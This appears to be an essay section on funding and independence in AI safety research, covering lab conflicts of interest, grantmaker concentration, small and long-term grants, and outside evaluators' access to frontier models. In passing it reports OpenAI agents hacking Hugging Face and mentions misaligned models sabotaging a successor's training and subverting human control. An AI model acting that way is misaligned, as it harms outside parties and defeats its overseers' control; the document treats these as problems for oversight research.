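In software engineering, contact with practitioners has few drawbacks. A bank that tries out a new debugging tool, for example, has no reason to hide that the tool doesn't work. Spinellis and Kotti want more of this contact, and point to Delft University of Technology's long collaborations with the bank ING, the toolmaker JetBrains and Meta. They also note that conferences with special tracks for practitioners rank considerably higher in patent citations.

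In AI safety, the practitioners with the most useful knowledge also have the largest conflict of interest. Engineers at frontier labs see models during training, where some of the worst problems begin, but their employer earns money from the model under study, and many of them own shares in the company. A hospital's software staff may run AI agents every day and know a lot about how they fail, but they see only the finished product.

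A conflict of interest can affect a lab's safety research even when its researchers are honest. The company decides which questions get staff and computing power, how long a study can hold up a release, and which findings are too sensitive to publish. Each decision may be sensible, but together they can leave the most awkward questions unanswered. For the same reason, regulators don't let a drug company decide on its own whether its drug is safe. Outsiders have a milder conflict, since an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model.

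The labs can reply that research done from a distance leads to worse mistakes. OpenAI's experience with the long-task model supports this, because the failures appeared only when people used it inside the company. Some outside evaluators agree that they need to be close to the labs' work. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage before its release, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses the model.

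Both sides want researchers close to the models, but they disagree about whether those researchers can work for someone other than the developer. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that they can. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation partly resembles the action research that Yue and colleagues find missing, since the researchers went into an organisation to study a real problem. But six days is very short, and the visit depended on OpenAI's agreement.

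### A second large grantmaker

Research that is independent of the labs also needs other funding, and Coefficient Giving supplies most of the grants. If donors had another $1 billion a year for AI safety, they could give it to Coefficient or set up a second grantmaker of the same size.

The main argument for a second large funder is that many organisations could not replace Coefficient's money if they lost it, so one programme officer's doubtful judgement could close them. A large funder can also fail suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which had planned to give large sums to AI safety, collapsed in 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Few organisations are equally good at assessing a $100 million grant and a $100,000 one, because the two need different amounts of checking and different deadlines.

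A second grantmaker also gives good projects another chance. If each grantmaker wrongly turns down 30% of good projects, two that judge independently will both turn down only 9%. But a second grantmaker also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded, such as a study that teaches people how to defeat a model's safeguards. If each grantmaker mistakenly funds 5% of those, at least one of the two will fund almost 10%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic funder decides for everyone. Grantmakers can reduce the danger by sharing their assessments, but if they end up agreeing about everything, the field loses the benefit of a second opinion.

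Concentration also has advantages. Few people can assess technical safety research, and a large team can see most of the field, notice when two groups are doing the same work and move quickly on a big project. Coefficient, for example, confirmed Resolution's $160 million in six weeks. A new grantmaker would start with less experience, might fund some projects twice by accident and would probably try to hire Coefficient's staff.

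The OpenAI Foundation shows how this could happen. It hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the two organisations share notes and have many of the same initial priorities, so they may not be very different funders even though they are separate.

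Berger also defends philanthropy's role in general. He argues that governments are slow, that their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He says organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic money. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and was one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack.

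Berger recalls that AI safety seemed a very strange cause about ten years ago. Coefficient's predecessor could support AI safety because it disagreed with most other foundations. This history is a good argument for having a funder like Coefficient, but it doesn't show that one is enough, because the next neglected idea may need a funder that disagrees with Coefficient.

The source of a new funder's money also matters. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just as the need for it grows. A smaller budget is plausible if donors hold those shares. A greater need is less certain, because a crash would also leave companies with less money to train new models, although a company short of cash might cut its safety staff first. A second grantmaker would add the most if its staff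 came from outside Coefficient's circle and its money from outside the AI industry. However, AI fortunes are the most likely source of new money, so donors may have to settle for staff from outside that circle.

### Small, fast and delegated grants

Small grants let a funder try ideas that do not yet justify a large one. In a submission to the White House, IFP, an American think tank, describes several ways to speed them up. A programme officer can choose projects without a committee. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer approve a project when the others disagree, which may help because committees tend to penalise novel ideas. The National Science Foundation used fast grants to respond to COVID-19 sooner than the National Institutes of Health did. IFP also cites evidence that researchers spend up to 44% of their time on grant applications and reports.

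Small grants take a lot of staff time for the money they give away. If a $50,000 grant takes 20 hours to assess, giving away $100 million this way would mean 2,000 grants and 40,000 hours. That is a year's full-time work for about 22 people, or most of Coefficient's AI safety grant staff.

Delegation, or regranting, is one way round this. The funder gives other people a budget to distribute as they see fit. If 100 researchers each had $1 million to give out in grants of $50,000, each would make 20 grants. At 20 hours per grant, this would take ten weeks of the year, which is too much for someone who is supposed to be doing research. Delegation works only if regranters decide much faster than a grantmaker would, which they can do when they already know the applicants. This knowledge is useful, but it also means that money may go to friends and former colleagues. Publishing every grant with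 the regranter's reasons and connections would help, though it would use up some of the time saved.

Critics of small grants also worry that the field will end up with hundreds of weak projects, many of them alike. Some duplication is useful. When feedback is poor, a second team that repeats an experiment may find a mistake, as happened with the supposedly instant cures for emergent misalignment. A public list of grants would prevent some of the wasteful duplication that occurs when neither team knows about the other. However, no number of small grants can replace a project that needs 50 people in one place. IFP itself says there is more evidence about the problems of American science funding than about what would solve them.

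### Long grants to people

Funders can also pay for a person instead of a project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of American life scientists, provides the best-known evidence. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. It is fairly forgiving at the first review, and scientists who lose their appointment get about two years of reduced funding. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health usually lasts three to five years, pays for a project defined in advance, and is hard to renew if the project has gone badly.

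Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The control group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked under the standard system, because the institute chooses people who are already successful and a comparison with average scientists would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records made them likely candidates for appointment, and compared how each group's work changed after the appointment date.

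The Howard Hughes appointments increased scientists' output by about 39%, and their output of papers in the top 1% for citations by about 96%. The scientists also moved into new subjects and had more failures, with about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones.

Azoulay and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But someone who publishes 39% more papers will probably have more bad ones anyway, so the failures are weak evidence by themselves. The move into new subjects is better evidence of exploration.

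The study can't fully separate the effect of freedom from the other benefits of the appointment. Howard Hughes scientists also had generous funding and a prestigious title, which may attract good students and citations. The selection committee may also have spotted promise that the scientists' publication records didn't show. IFP points out that the programme has produced more than 30 Nobel laureates since 1978, but a charity that picks outstanding scientists would have some laureates even if its money made no difference. Still, the carefully chosen control group makes this study much stronger evidence than most of what is available on how to fund research.

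The Howard Hughes result is evidence for letting scientists choose their own questions, but not particularly for the hands-on model, because many Howard Hughes scientists run large laboratories with paid staff. The result fits the history of REST, where DARPA supplied a lot of money and left Fielding free to choose his problem.

The approach could work less well in AI safety for several reasons. The institute can choose from thousands of biologists with long records, while few AI safety researchers have even ten years' experience. Its reviewers can also see after five years whether a biologist's experiments have led anywhere, but an AI safety grantmaker may not be able to tell whether five years of work on a future failure has been useful. A grantmaker who forgives early failure could therefore end up never noticing failure at all. Five years may also be too long to wait if the dangerous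 systems come sooner.

A shorter version would avoid some of these problems. A grantmaker could fund three years of salary and computing for researchers who have one or two good results. It would not fix a project, and it would review them on what they had learned. This would suit someone like Wentworth, who already had an agenda. A beginner still learning to choose problems might do better in a group. Grants for defined projects would still make sense for work with a clear goal, such as building a test. IFP estimates that about three quarters of grants from the National Institutes of Health are for projects, and it wants to add other kinds of grants while keeping these.

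### Access for outsiders

None of these grants would give a researcher access to a frontier model's internals. Anyone can pay to query a model, and the labs also give some access away. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, reports that the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers outside researchers a stipend, technical support and the use of OpenAI's models. This helps, but the researchers then depend on the company for both their income and their access. A grantmaker or government could pay the stipends and computing bills instead.

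Deeper access is harder to buy because the companies have reasons to refuse it. Charnock and colleagues name two main obstacles, security and staff time. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to get around its safeguards, and those who work with several companies may carry one company's secrets to another. Even token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. Staff time is an obstacle because somebody at the company has to set up the access and supervise it. Outside money could pay for that person, but it couldn't make up for the damage from a leak.

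Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the security risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor opens, and supervised reading rooms. They are probably right about documents, but some technical tools for studying a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such arrangements (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo planned to send six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards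 Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four things to examine, including whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the models' reasoning about doing so. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Many safety researchers were disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By early December, Apollo's head of research was saying that OpenAI had treated the job as covering only one part of one model's training (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI can also remove confidential information from Apollo's final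 report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilots don't meet the promise, but welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let good evaluators in.

The most valuable term may be that Apollo can tell the public what it was not allowed to see. Without that right, readers could not tell whether Apollo found no problems only because its search was narrow. But the right doesn't give Apollo more access, and a company that dislikes the publicity can decline another evaluation. A legal requirement for access would be more dependable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a very large one.

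Employee-level access will probably go to a few organisations that can satisfy a company's security team and lawyers. Independent researchers are unlikely to be among them, and might benefit more from a simpler measure, continued access to old models. Companies regularly replace their models, and once an old one is gone, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it. Keeping old models available would use some of the companies' computing power but reveal few new secrets.
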